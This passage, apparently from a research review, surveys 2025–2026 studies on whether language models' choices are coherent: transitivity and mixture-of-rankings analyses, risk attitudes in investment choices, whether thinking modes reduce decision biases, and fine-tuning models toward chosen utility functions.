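The team then repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The table shows the median excess over the null model, in percentage points, for 27 of the 28 model-task pairs. The excess was positive and statistically significant under all eight conditions in every case.

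| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.59 | 1.15 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.76 | 2.40 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.29 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.64 | 2.75 | 2.41 | 4.14 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 9.24 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 7.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.93 | 3.79 | 3.03 | 5.51 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.59 | 1.72 | 0.02 | – |

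All seven models are tuned, so again we can't compare them with base models. But two of them, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, share a base model, which gives us some evidence about reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 14B, which learned from the worked solutions of the larger DeepSeek-R1, had a smaller excess than Qwen on jokes, cities and half-lives, but about twice as large an excess on the moral dilemmas. Reasoning training may have mainly improved consistency on questions where there is something to work out, although jokes don't fit that explanation and a single pair of models is weak evidence. As with the earlier transitivity tests, a model that chose by coin toss would pass, so a small excess doesn't prove coherence.

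### What the null model leaves out

A tendency to favour the first option can inflate the figures in the table. Within each condition, the item with the lower number in the team's list was either always first or always second. If a model has one stable ranking but also favours the first option, this tendency helps an item in some comparisons and hurts it in others, which is enough to break strong stochastic transitivity. Pooling both orders equally removes this problem if the tendency is constant. The pooled data also failed the test in nearly every case, so option order probably doesn't explain the whole result.

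The null model also assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, whereas the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A has a spread of 2 while the others have a spread of 0.5. The formula gives A over B 69% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C 83%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92% for A over C, so this chooser violates it despite having a single ranking. Being less certain about some outcomes than others is hardly irrational. The failures therefore rule out a single ranking with equal noise, but not every model with one utility per outcome.

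But no set of average utilities can produce a cycle in the majority choices, such as the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, except by sampling accident. This is true whatever the spreads. Chawla and colleagues don't report how many of the failures are cycles of this kind.

### Why several rankings can fit better

Their explanation, like the mixture model in Song and colleagues' study, is based on the idea that a model draws one of several rankings for each answer. Suppose a model must choose which of two people to save. In 60% of its answers, it uses a ranking that protects the vulnerable and puts a child first, then a doctor, then an executive. In the other 40%, it ranks by status and puts the doctor first, then the executive, then the child.

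| Choice | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Child over doctor | 60% |
| Doctor over executive | 100% |
| Child over executive | 60% |

Each ranking is coherent, but together they violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the child to beat the executive every time. A model with a single ranking, fitted to the first two rows, would predict nearly 100% for the last row. A mixture of the two rankings correctly predicts 60%.

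Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. In their model, a chooser draws ranking k with probability π_k. It then picks between the two items at random with probability α_k, and otherwise picks item i over item j with probability σ(θ_ik − θ_jk), where θ_ik is the score of item i in that ranking. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. It improved predictions most on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

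The effective number of rankings summarizes each mixture. It is 2 for an even split between two rankings and close to 1 if one dominates. For the moral dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though the method became less accurate with five rankings in tests on simulated data. Pooled answers from people gave 2.57. The largest human ranking, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, as did Gemma 4's only ranking. Another human ranking, with 26%, favored doctors and executives.

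If it takes several rankings to describe a model's choices, that does not necessarily mean the model has several sets of values, because several rankings were also needed to describe the models' answers to factual questions. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third out of 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which suggests confusion about Denver's size.

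Mixtures do not explain every failure. In eight of the 28 combinations, including OLMo 3 on half-lives (an excess of 7.71 points), the fit produced a single ranking even though there were more violations than the null model allows. Noise that differs between items might be the cause. Noise shared between comparisons could also look like a mixture, and the team had no independent evidence, for example from the models' written reasoning, that the inferred rankings were real.

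This limits what we can learn from a single utility function, but doesn't make it useless. In the example with the child, a single ranking correctly predicts the majority choice in all three pairs and would score 100% on the accuracy measure that Mazeika and colleagues used. But a user sees only one answer, and 40% of the answers come from a ranking that puts the child last. A high accuracy score is evidence that a model has a dominant ranking, but not that every answer comes from it.

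### Reading preferences from a model's internal scores

Those studies estimated probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Buchanan and Foster could read them directly from the seven open models in their study. Before it writes a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write. At the usual sampling setting,

ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = score of A − score of B.

The gap between the scores therefore measures how strongly the model favours one answer, as the utility difference does in the S-shaped curve. For the five closed models, the gap was mostly estimated from repeated answers.

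Each option was an investment with a stated average return, from 2% to 18%, and a standard deviation, from 10% to 55%. The standard deviation measures how widely returns vary, and so how risky the investment is. The study has six tests, each with a perfect score of 1.

| Test | What the model must do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the offered letters | 0.76 to 1 |
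| Reflexivity | Split evenly between two identical investments | 0 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favour an investment with a higher return and less risk | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Follow one ranking across three pairs | 0.86 to 1 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as an investment gradually improves from worse than another to better | 1 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two investments when a third, worse than both, joins the list | 0.12 to 0.92 |

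Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk by fitting

V = μ − β × (s² + μ²),

where μ is the average return and s the standard deviation, both in percent. A chooser with β = 0 looks only at the average return, and a positive β means caution. All 12 models had a positive β, but the size varied almost fourfold. Take a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier investment has the higher V if β is below about 0.0046. Qwen 3 8B, at 0.0031, would usually choose it, and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.0114, would usually choose the safer one. No calculation can say which of them is right.

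| Model | Caution (β) | Identical options | Worse option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
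| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The finding that every model is cautious depends partly on the wording. When the team presented the same investments in a compact layout, the β of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, making it practically indifferent to risk. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. These changes are as large as the differences between models. Llama's choices were still fully transitive in the compact layout, so it ranked the investments consistently within each layout, but the ranking changed between layouts.

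### The ranking holds but its strength shifts

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds between two options shouldn't depend on what else is on the list. This isn't always a sensible requirement, since a second, nearly identical bus service will probably take more passengers from the first bus than from the train. But here the added investment is worse than both of the others, so there is no good reason to choose it. A mixture of rankings wouldn't justify a failure either, because if every ranking puts the new option last, none selects it and the original shares stay the same.

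The score for this test is 2 ÷ (1 + f), where f is the factor by which the odds change. GPT-4o's average score of 0.301 corresponds to a factor of about 5.6. Suppose it chooses investment A over B at odds of 20 to 1, and adding a worse investment C shifts the odds towards B by this factor. The odds fall to about 3.5 to 1, and A's share of the choices between A and B falls from 95% to 78%, so A is still chosen more often. If the odds started at 3 to 1, they would fall to about 0.53 to 1, and A's share would drop from 75% to 35%. An irrelevant option therefore reverses the preference when f is larger than the original odds.

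Changing the order of the options has the same kind of effect. On average, Qwen 3 14B adds 1.38 to the score gap in favour of whichever investment comes first. If the gap favours A by 4 before this shift, the model chooses A more than 90% of the time in either position. If the gap favours A by only 1, the model chooses A 92% of the time when A comes first and 41% when A comes second.

This habit also affects choices between different investments, although Buchanan and Foster write that it appears only when the investments are identical and so has no economic consequence. In their own appendix, they count how often the seven open models picked the same position after the options swapped places, which means that position rather than content decided the choice. This never happened when one investment was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against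 risk and in 42% of pairs designed to be about equal in value. They also write that models with a strong position habit tend to be the ones most affected by an added option, but the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24 across the 12 models in the table.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret position habits more charitably, as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

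But someone who is truly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take the money if it rises by a dollar. If a model instead answers "A" for every sum from $2,500 to $3,500, a trader who controls the order of the options can exploit it. The trader buys the model's car by listing $2,500 first, then sells it back for $3,500 by listing the car first, leaving the model $1,000 poorer. Averaged over both orders, the model's answers would show only a 50-50 preference and hide this loss.

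Models are also inconsistent when they express the strength of a preference in money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models judge how much a person would pay for things. If the answer is $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug, a $10 payment should make the person indifferent to swapping one for the other. The models' answers departed from this rule, and the team concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize them.

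### What one-token answers can show

Buchanan and Foster had the models answer with a single token, so their results describe the models' defaults after training and can't show what a reasoning model would choose after working through the options. These defaults matter when a model answers at once, as many deployed models do. Developers can also change them by fine-tuning, which the same study used to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen attitude to risk.

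In a small additional test, four of the chat models explained their reasoning before choosing. All four became more responsive to the value of the investments, but the effect of the order in which the options were listed grew even more. For Llama 3.1 8B, listing an option first had about the same effect as adding 4.5 percentage points to its return when the model answered at once, and about 14 points when it explained its reasoning beforehand. Qwen 3 8B switched to favoring the option listed second. None of the four models used a thinking mode, so the test shows the effect of asking for an explanation, not of reasoning training.

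## 2026: does thinking before answering reduce bias?

The Olmo 3 checkpoints couldn't show whether reasoning models choose differently because of their training or because they write out their reasoning first. This is easier to test with many recent models, because users can turn thinking on or off without retraining the model. If a model chooses better with thinking on, training alone can't explain the improvement, because the model has the same training in both modes. In 2026, one study that used this switch found that thinking made choices between gambles much more consistent. Another found no sign that it reduced bias in management decisions.

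### Gambles with thinking on and off

Tak and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They also tested Llama 3.1, which has no thinking mode, and the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3, which have different weights. They began with a test for each axiom of expected utility.

| Axiom | Example | To pass, the model must |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | pick the same option both times |
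| Transitivity | Three pairs drawn from three options, some of them moral choices about lying to save a life | avoid a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 | switch only once |
| Independence | Two options, then the same two mixed with a third outcome | keep the same preference |

Models that thought before answering complied more often, across families and sizes. The paper shows these scores only in charts. Its completeness test mostly measures whether a model makes the same choice when the options are reordered, so some of the improvement may come from a weaker tendency to choose by position.

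In the tests of continuity and independence, the model was also told to maximize its monetary gain, so the tests partly measure how well it follows an instruction. The published example of an independence question is easy too. It offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who likes money prefers the first option, whatever their attitude to risk. Many people violate the same axiom by switching from a certain $3,000 to a long-odds $4,000, so that pair of choices is a much harder test.

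The questions about risk included no such instruction. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of paying. They set the prize so that the gamble's expected value was between 5% and 15% above or below the sure amount, which made 320 combinations. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal. Without thinking, models often gambled at about the same rate on both sides of that point.

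These questions measure attitude to risk more precisely than the three pairs that Ge and colleagues used. A chooser with utility x^ρ who picks the option with the higher expected value on all 320 questions must have a ρ between about 0.96 and 1.04, whereas the three pairs allowed anything from about 0.73 to 1.24. The team's own estimate for Qwen3-4B with thinking was close to 1. They also found that the model took stated probabilities roughly at face value and weighed losses about as heavily as gains.

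Reasoning training was therefore not enough to make Qwen3's choices follow expected value when the model answered without thinking first. Turning thinking off is an imperfect control, however, because Alibaba also trained Qwen3 to answer directly. Doing so removes the reasoning text and also changes which trained behavior the model uses.

### What thinking didn't fix

The same model was still easy to exploit in some other choices. Tak and colleagues asked for the lowest price at which it would sell an object it owned, such as a mug, and the highest price at which it would buy one. People usually ask for more than they would pay, a pattern called the endowment effect. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 on average and buy for $7.89. A trader could sell it an object at the higher price, buy it back at the lower one and make $2.72 each time.

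Every model tested had this reversed gap, with or without thinking. To check whether the models took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, the team told Qwen3-4B that the object was a gift and that somebody else wanted to buy it. Its average asking price was still only $4.13.

Choices over time were also odd. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B accepted less extra money for a longer delay than for a shorter one. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for the longer delay, as expected, but it did so with thinking on or off, so thinking doesn't explain the result.

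Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to one with an unknown mixture when drawing red won the prize. This preference alone isn't irrational, although the paper counts it as a deviation from rational choice. Someone who suspects that the unknown urn has few red balls should prefer the known one. The preference would contradict expected utility only if the same chooser also preferred the known urn when drawing black won.

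A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, and then chose the $30. A prompt can also change the goal that thinking serves. When told to act as if it were afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the gamble was.

### Thirty management decisions

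Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more thinking reduces bias on questions that look less like arithmetic. Kraishan took 30 short scenarios, five for each of six biases, from the management questions that Itzhak and colleagues had used for cross-tuning. Each scenario had a control version and a version with a supposedly irrelevant feature, such as an arbitrary number. The models answered on a 7- or 11-option scale, and Kraishan collected ten answers to each version at each setting, for 12,350 calls in all.

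The bias score is

s = k × (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) ÷ (n − 1).

Here n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the same direction as in people. If an arbitrary number moves the average answer from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2. Kraishan also used the absolute value of the score, which counts a shift in either direction as bias.

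The seven entries in the study come from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears twice, with and without thinking, and GPT-5.1 appears once, with thinking switched on or off. In these two families, the weights are the same with and without thinking. Thinking can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen3 Thinking model, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. The models in those two comparisons differ in training as well as thinking.

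### Tokens used are the dose

Kraishan asked for thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but the models used very different amounts from those. The average numbers of thinking tokens per answer are below.

| Limit requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
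| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its limits and used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. The service that passed on the requests converted all three of GPT-5.1's limits into the same effort level. GPT-5.1 therefore did the same amount of thinking each time, and plotting its bias against the requested limit would wrongly suggest that eight times as much thinking makes no difference. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the limits, and 79% of R1's answers went over the 1,024-token limit. Kraishan therefore measured the amount of thinking by the tokens used, and left out the answers that R1 and Qwen3 gave at a limit of zero.

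Other studies have had the same problem. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had to use Gemini 3 Flash's "minimal" setting as its version without thinking, although the model still reasons a little there. Even with thinking turned off completely, a model may still reason in its visible answer, which *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines.

### No measurable benefit

In all four families, the thinking version had a slightly larger average bias, ignoring direction. The difference ranged from 0.015 for Qwen3 to 0.056 for GPT-5.1. The average across families was +0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074 (p = .157). A difference of this size could easily be due to the choice of scenarios, so the study gives no good evidence that thinking increases bias.

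The study also can't rule out a modest effect. Given how much the results varied between the 30 scenarios, the true average difference would have to be at least about 0.06 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly a quarter of the bias in the non-thinking versions of the three families other than Claude, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.29. The interval does make a large average reduction unlikely on scenarios like these. Each bias was tested with only five scenarios, so the study can rule out much less about any single bias.

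Bias didn't fall as models used more thinking tokens either. Claude's bias rose by 0.0029 with each doubling of tokens, or about 0.03 between no thinking and 620 tokens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's bias rose by 0.0084 per doubling, which was significant in one test but not in another. Since the amount GPT-5.1 thought hardly varied once thinking was on, this slope mostly reflects the difference between thinking on and off. The slopes for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were also flat, but the limits barely changed how much these models thought, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of more thinking.

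*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often models put a protected subject first when the physical consequences favoured the other choice. Several models did this less often at higher thinking settings, but the decline wasn't steady and didn't occur in every model.

### Anchoring stays and other biases reverse

The average hides large differences between the six biases.

| Bias | Irrelevant feature or habit | Average score | 95% interval |
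|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An arbitrary number pulls estimates towards it | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | The same facts appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation | Evidence for an existing belief counts for more | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment favours carrying on | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
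| Availability | Things that come to mind easily seem likelier | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Anchoring was the only bias in the same direction as in humans, and it appeared in every model. The effects for framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were in the opposite direction in every model. Only the anchoring and framing effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

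A reversed framing effect is still a failure of invariance, like GPT-3's in the two-stage gamble, and this one is twice as large as the anchoring effect. But the reversals need an independent check. The researchers who wrote the scenarios found shifts in the human direction, and Kraishan couldn't establish why the new results differ. A single scoring mistake could reverse the sign of the effect in all seven models.

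The loss aversion score may not measure an error. Kraishan suggests that someone who maximizes expected value would produce the same reversal on these questions. If so, a model that moved closer to expected value would get a larger bias score. The loss aversion questions make up a sixth of the set, so a rise of 0.12 on them would add 0.02 to the overall difference of 0.031 and could hide an improvement on the other questions.

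Adding an instruction to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring more than thinking did. The anchoring score fell on all five scenarios, but the average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and narrowly missed significance (p = .057).

### Reasoning models and framing in 2025

An earlier study, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable to reasoning models. It tested 45 models for eight biases, using questions based on 220 scenarios. It concluded that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models of their size, but had no comparable advantage on other biases. The table shows the share of unbiased answers for two reasoning models and a conversational model of the same size, all built on the same base model.

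| Bias | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.602 | 0.818 | 0.865 |
| Representativeness | 0.401 | 0.587 | 0.515 |
| Interpretation | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.814 |
| Prospect theory | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.722 |
| Confirmation | 0.922 | 0.987 | 0.963 |
| Anchoring | 0.723 | 0.776 | 0.728 |
| Overattribution | 0.582 | 0.622 | 0.687 |
| Availability | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.944 |

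QwQ-32B scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, with the largest gain on framing. The gain on representativeness, which here means judging people's jobs by stereotypes, was nearly as large. The paper's summary therefore understates the advantage, at least for this comparison. Some of the advantage could come from the scoring, which counts an irrelevant answer as unbiased.

The framing questions also differ from the usual kind. In one example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's success rate is 89%, so one subtraction gives the right answer. Kraishan's result on framing doesn't contradict this finding, because "framing" refers to a different test in each study. Knipper and colleagues also compared different models, not one model in two modes, so their results can't separate the effect of written reasoning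 from the effect of the training behind it.

### The same odds as a story and as symbols

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, varied the setting of a question while keeping the odds fixed. Each scenario offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, so every option had an expected value of half a point. One version described the points as gains and the other as ways to prevent losses. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and subtracted the average score for gains from the average for losses. Claude Sonnet 4 answered with thinking off and on.

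| Scenario | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 |

Ignoring the signs, the average effect is 0.57 in both modes. Thinking changed almost nothing, and this comparison again keeps the model the same.

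The largest effect, however, may not be a bias, because the gain and loss versions of the championship scenario differ in more than wording. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, and a coach who wants to win should take a certain half-point lead over a 50% or 25% chance of a bigger one. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and none of the options can save the game. Without this scenario, the average effect is 0.37 with thinking off and 0.39 with it on.

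Payne then gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 the same odds in mathematical notation, without a story. GPT-4o said the options were equally good in 98% of cases, and o3 did so every time. When Payne made them choose, both took the certain option in all 399 valid answers, whether the problem was about gains or losses. The framing effect disappeared in both the conversational model and the reasoning model because the format of the question had changed. The models also appear to have taken the notation to mean that value was proportional to points, which makes expected value the right standard.

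There is no mathematical reason to choose the certain option in a tie, but one of o3's answers described it as "a natural tie-breaker". Most of the models in Marks and Vollberg's study also chose the certain option in ties.

A model's probabilities can show a framing effect even when its choice stays the same. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that reports a probability for each option along with its choice. On a classic framing question, Jev almost always chose the certain option in the loss version, but it gave the risky option a probability 34 percentage points higher than in the gain version.

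### Does thinking help only when there is something to calculate?

These results suggest that thinking helps when a model recognizes a question as a calculation and the calculation shows that one option is better. Qwen3's gambles and the choice of surgeon meet both conditions, but Payne's stories meet only the first. By Payne's count, o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios. But the options had equal expected values, so its choice had to depend on something else, such as the story. The management scenarios mostly require judgments that can't be calculated, which would explain why thinking didn't weaken the anchor. Pricing a mug similarly requires judgment.

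Thinking may not help if nothing leads the model to check the numbers in its prompt. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B trusted sources with unsound figures about as much as sources with plausible ones, with thinking on or off. Recognizing a question as a famous psychology experiment doesn't necessarily prevent bias either. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the reasoning model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the effect. It then chose the sure option 99% of the time for gains and 38% for losses.

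Thinking can also improve results without reducing a bias. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) had Qwen3 models find hidden rules by proposing tests. With thinking on, they generally found more of the rules but were no more likely to look for evidence against their guesses.

The gain on stereotypes in Knipper and colleagues' study fits less well, because the right answer is that the description doesn't settle which person has which job, and arithmetic can't produce that answer. Perhaps thinking helps whenever a question has a right answer that the model can work out, with or without numbers.

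*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the calculation account. The researchers took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set, leaving out those that could vary only in quantity, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model then chose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes. It passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any worse version.

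| Model | Passed without thinking | Passed with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Here thinking made choices more consistent, even though the task required no arithmetic and there was no correct choice between the two outcomes. With thinking, the smallest model did about as well as the largest, and better than either larger model did without it.

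The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The runs with thinking turned on also used a different prompt, which told the model to reason carefully, so the prompt may explain part of the gain. As with preference cycles, the score can also improve just because thinking makes a model more decisive. A model that always rejects all seven versions passes the test, while one that chooses a better version 48% of the time and a worse one 50% of the time fails.

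## 2025 to 2026: training models to choose consistently

Most of the models in the earlier sections developed their patterns of choice as a side effect of training for other goals. In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained models to choose in a specified way and compared each one with the same model before that training. This gives more direct evidence about the effects of training than comparing released models does.

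However, the teams had different targets. Training can instill a particular preference, such as a set level of caution. It can also aim to make a model's choices coherent, whatever its preferences are, or unaffected by order and wording.

### Setting a model's caution

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to have a chosen attitude to risk. They used the formula from their tests of investment choices, in which an investment's value rises with its average return and falls with its risk, and a higher β means more caution. Before this training, the model had a β of about 0.009. They trained one copy towards 0.0045 and another towards 0.0001, at which a model nearly ignores risk.

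For each pair of investments, the formula gives a target for how strongly the model should favour one over the other:

ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = c × (V of A − V of B).

The constant c sets how decisive the model should be, and the training penalty grows with the distance between the model's log-odds and this target. The earlier example was a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. With c = 1, a model should take the riskier investment 98% of the time if β = 0.0001 and 53% of the time if β = 0.0045.

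After training on several thousand questions, the models had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on pairs they had not seen. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets fall inside the 95% intervals, but each estimate is more than three of their reported standard errors from its target. These differences are too small to matter in practice. Installing a utility function also made the strength of the models' preferences more coherent within this task. The formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the trained models' log-odds, up from 89% before training.

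Training only on the target preference did not make Buchanan and Foster's models invariant. Adding a third, plainly worse investment changed the odds between the original two more than it had before training. They then added penalties for several kinds of inconsistency. The log-odds had to change sign when the two investments swapped places, be zero when the investments were identical, and stay the same when a worse option was added. The log-odds for A over B and B over C also had to add up to those for A over C. In the table, 1 is a perfect score on each test.

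| Training | Identical options | Worse option added | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |
| Target β = 0.0045 only | 0.997 | 0.587 | 0.999 |
| Target β = 0.0045, with consistency penalties | 0.987 | 0.800 | 0.958 |
| Target β = 0.0001 only | 0.606 | 0.355 | 1.000 |
| Target β = 0.0001, with consistency penalties | 0.994 | 0.948 | 1.000 |

The untuned model scored high on the added-option test partly because its preferences were weak. Its log-odds responded to differences in V only about a twentieth as strongly as the trained models' did, so an extra option had little to disturb. Greater decisiveness also lowered the trained models' scores. In three runs with β = 0.0001 that differed only in c, the score fell from 0.948 at c = 1 to 0.857 at c = 2 and 0.496 at c = 4.

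The more cautious model became slightly less transitive when the penalties were added, with cycles in 5 of 120 trios, even though one penalty targeted cycles. This could be chance, since there was only one run of each kind.

The held-out questions used new pairs of investments but kept the task, wording and one-token answers from training. The invariance tests also covered the same changes as the penalties. Buchanan and Foster tried other wordings only on the untuned models, and with one of those wordings Llama's caution almost disappeared. We therefore don't know whether a level of caution set by training would persist in a new layout, let alone carry over to insurance or medical decisions.

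### Teaching a utility function through one game

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested transfer much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 examples of a single game and then gave it other games, moral dilemmas and a pricing task.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees whether the first cooperated or defected before choosing. In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34.

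One version of the model, the self-interested agent, learned to maximize its own expected points. The other, the moral agent, learned to maximize an equal mix of its own expected points and the points it would get if the other player used the same strategy. The second quantity represents Kant's idea of acting as one would want everyone to act. Each example contained the payoffs, the calculation and the best strategy, so the training was supervised imitation of worked solutions. The calculations assumed that 33% of opponents cooperate when moving first, 28% repay cooperation, and 11% cooperate after a defection.

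In the example, the self-interested agent should always defect when moving second, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. When moving first, it expects

0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating, and
0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting,

so it should cooperate. The moral agent should cooperate first and also repay cooperation. This lowers its own expected score, averaged over both roles, from 51.2 to 49.7. But if both players followed the same rule, each would average 81 points, compared with 62 if both followed the self-interested one.

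Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six sets of payoffs in this game and in two others. In the trust game, a player who has received an investment can return part of the proceeds or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, a player accepts a proposed split or rejects it, in which case both players get 10 points.

| Choice | Self-interest requires | Untuned GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
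|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | depends on beliefs | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Repay cooperation | never | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperate after a defection | never | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Return money in the trust game | never | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accept 15 points instead of 10 | always | 54% | 0% | 2% |

The training clearly worked for second moves in the trained game, but less well for first moves. The self-interested agent always cooperated when moving first, even when defecting paid 90 points against a cooperator and mutual cooperation paid only 45. With those payoffs, and given what the agent said it expected of its opponent, cooperating had an expected payoff of about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many payoffs for which cooperating first was best.

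Transfer to the other games was weaker still. The self-interested agent returned money more than half the time in the trust game. In the ultimatum game, it always turned down 15 points to get 10, which no belief about the other player can justify. The untuned model accepted the 15 points about half the time, so training had moved the agent further from self-interest on that question. The moral agent also almost always refused, although accepting would give both players more.

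The tests limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for the calculation that the examples had taught and may explain some of these failures. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini had no special training for these games, but they came closer to consistent self-interest than the agent trained for it. They rarely cooperated except when accepting offers in the ultimatum game. The untuned GPT-4o remained highly cooperative even when prompted to be self-interested.

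### From games to cars and prices

The agents also differed outside games, but not always in the direction their utility functions imply. In one dilemma, a self-driving car carries the agent and one other passenger, and must sacrifice either the two of them or 20 pedestrians. The self-interested agent rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 20 out of 100 when the other passenger was a relative and 87.5 when it was a coworker. The moral agent's ratings were about 66 with a relative and 67 with a coworker.

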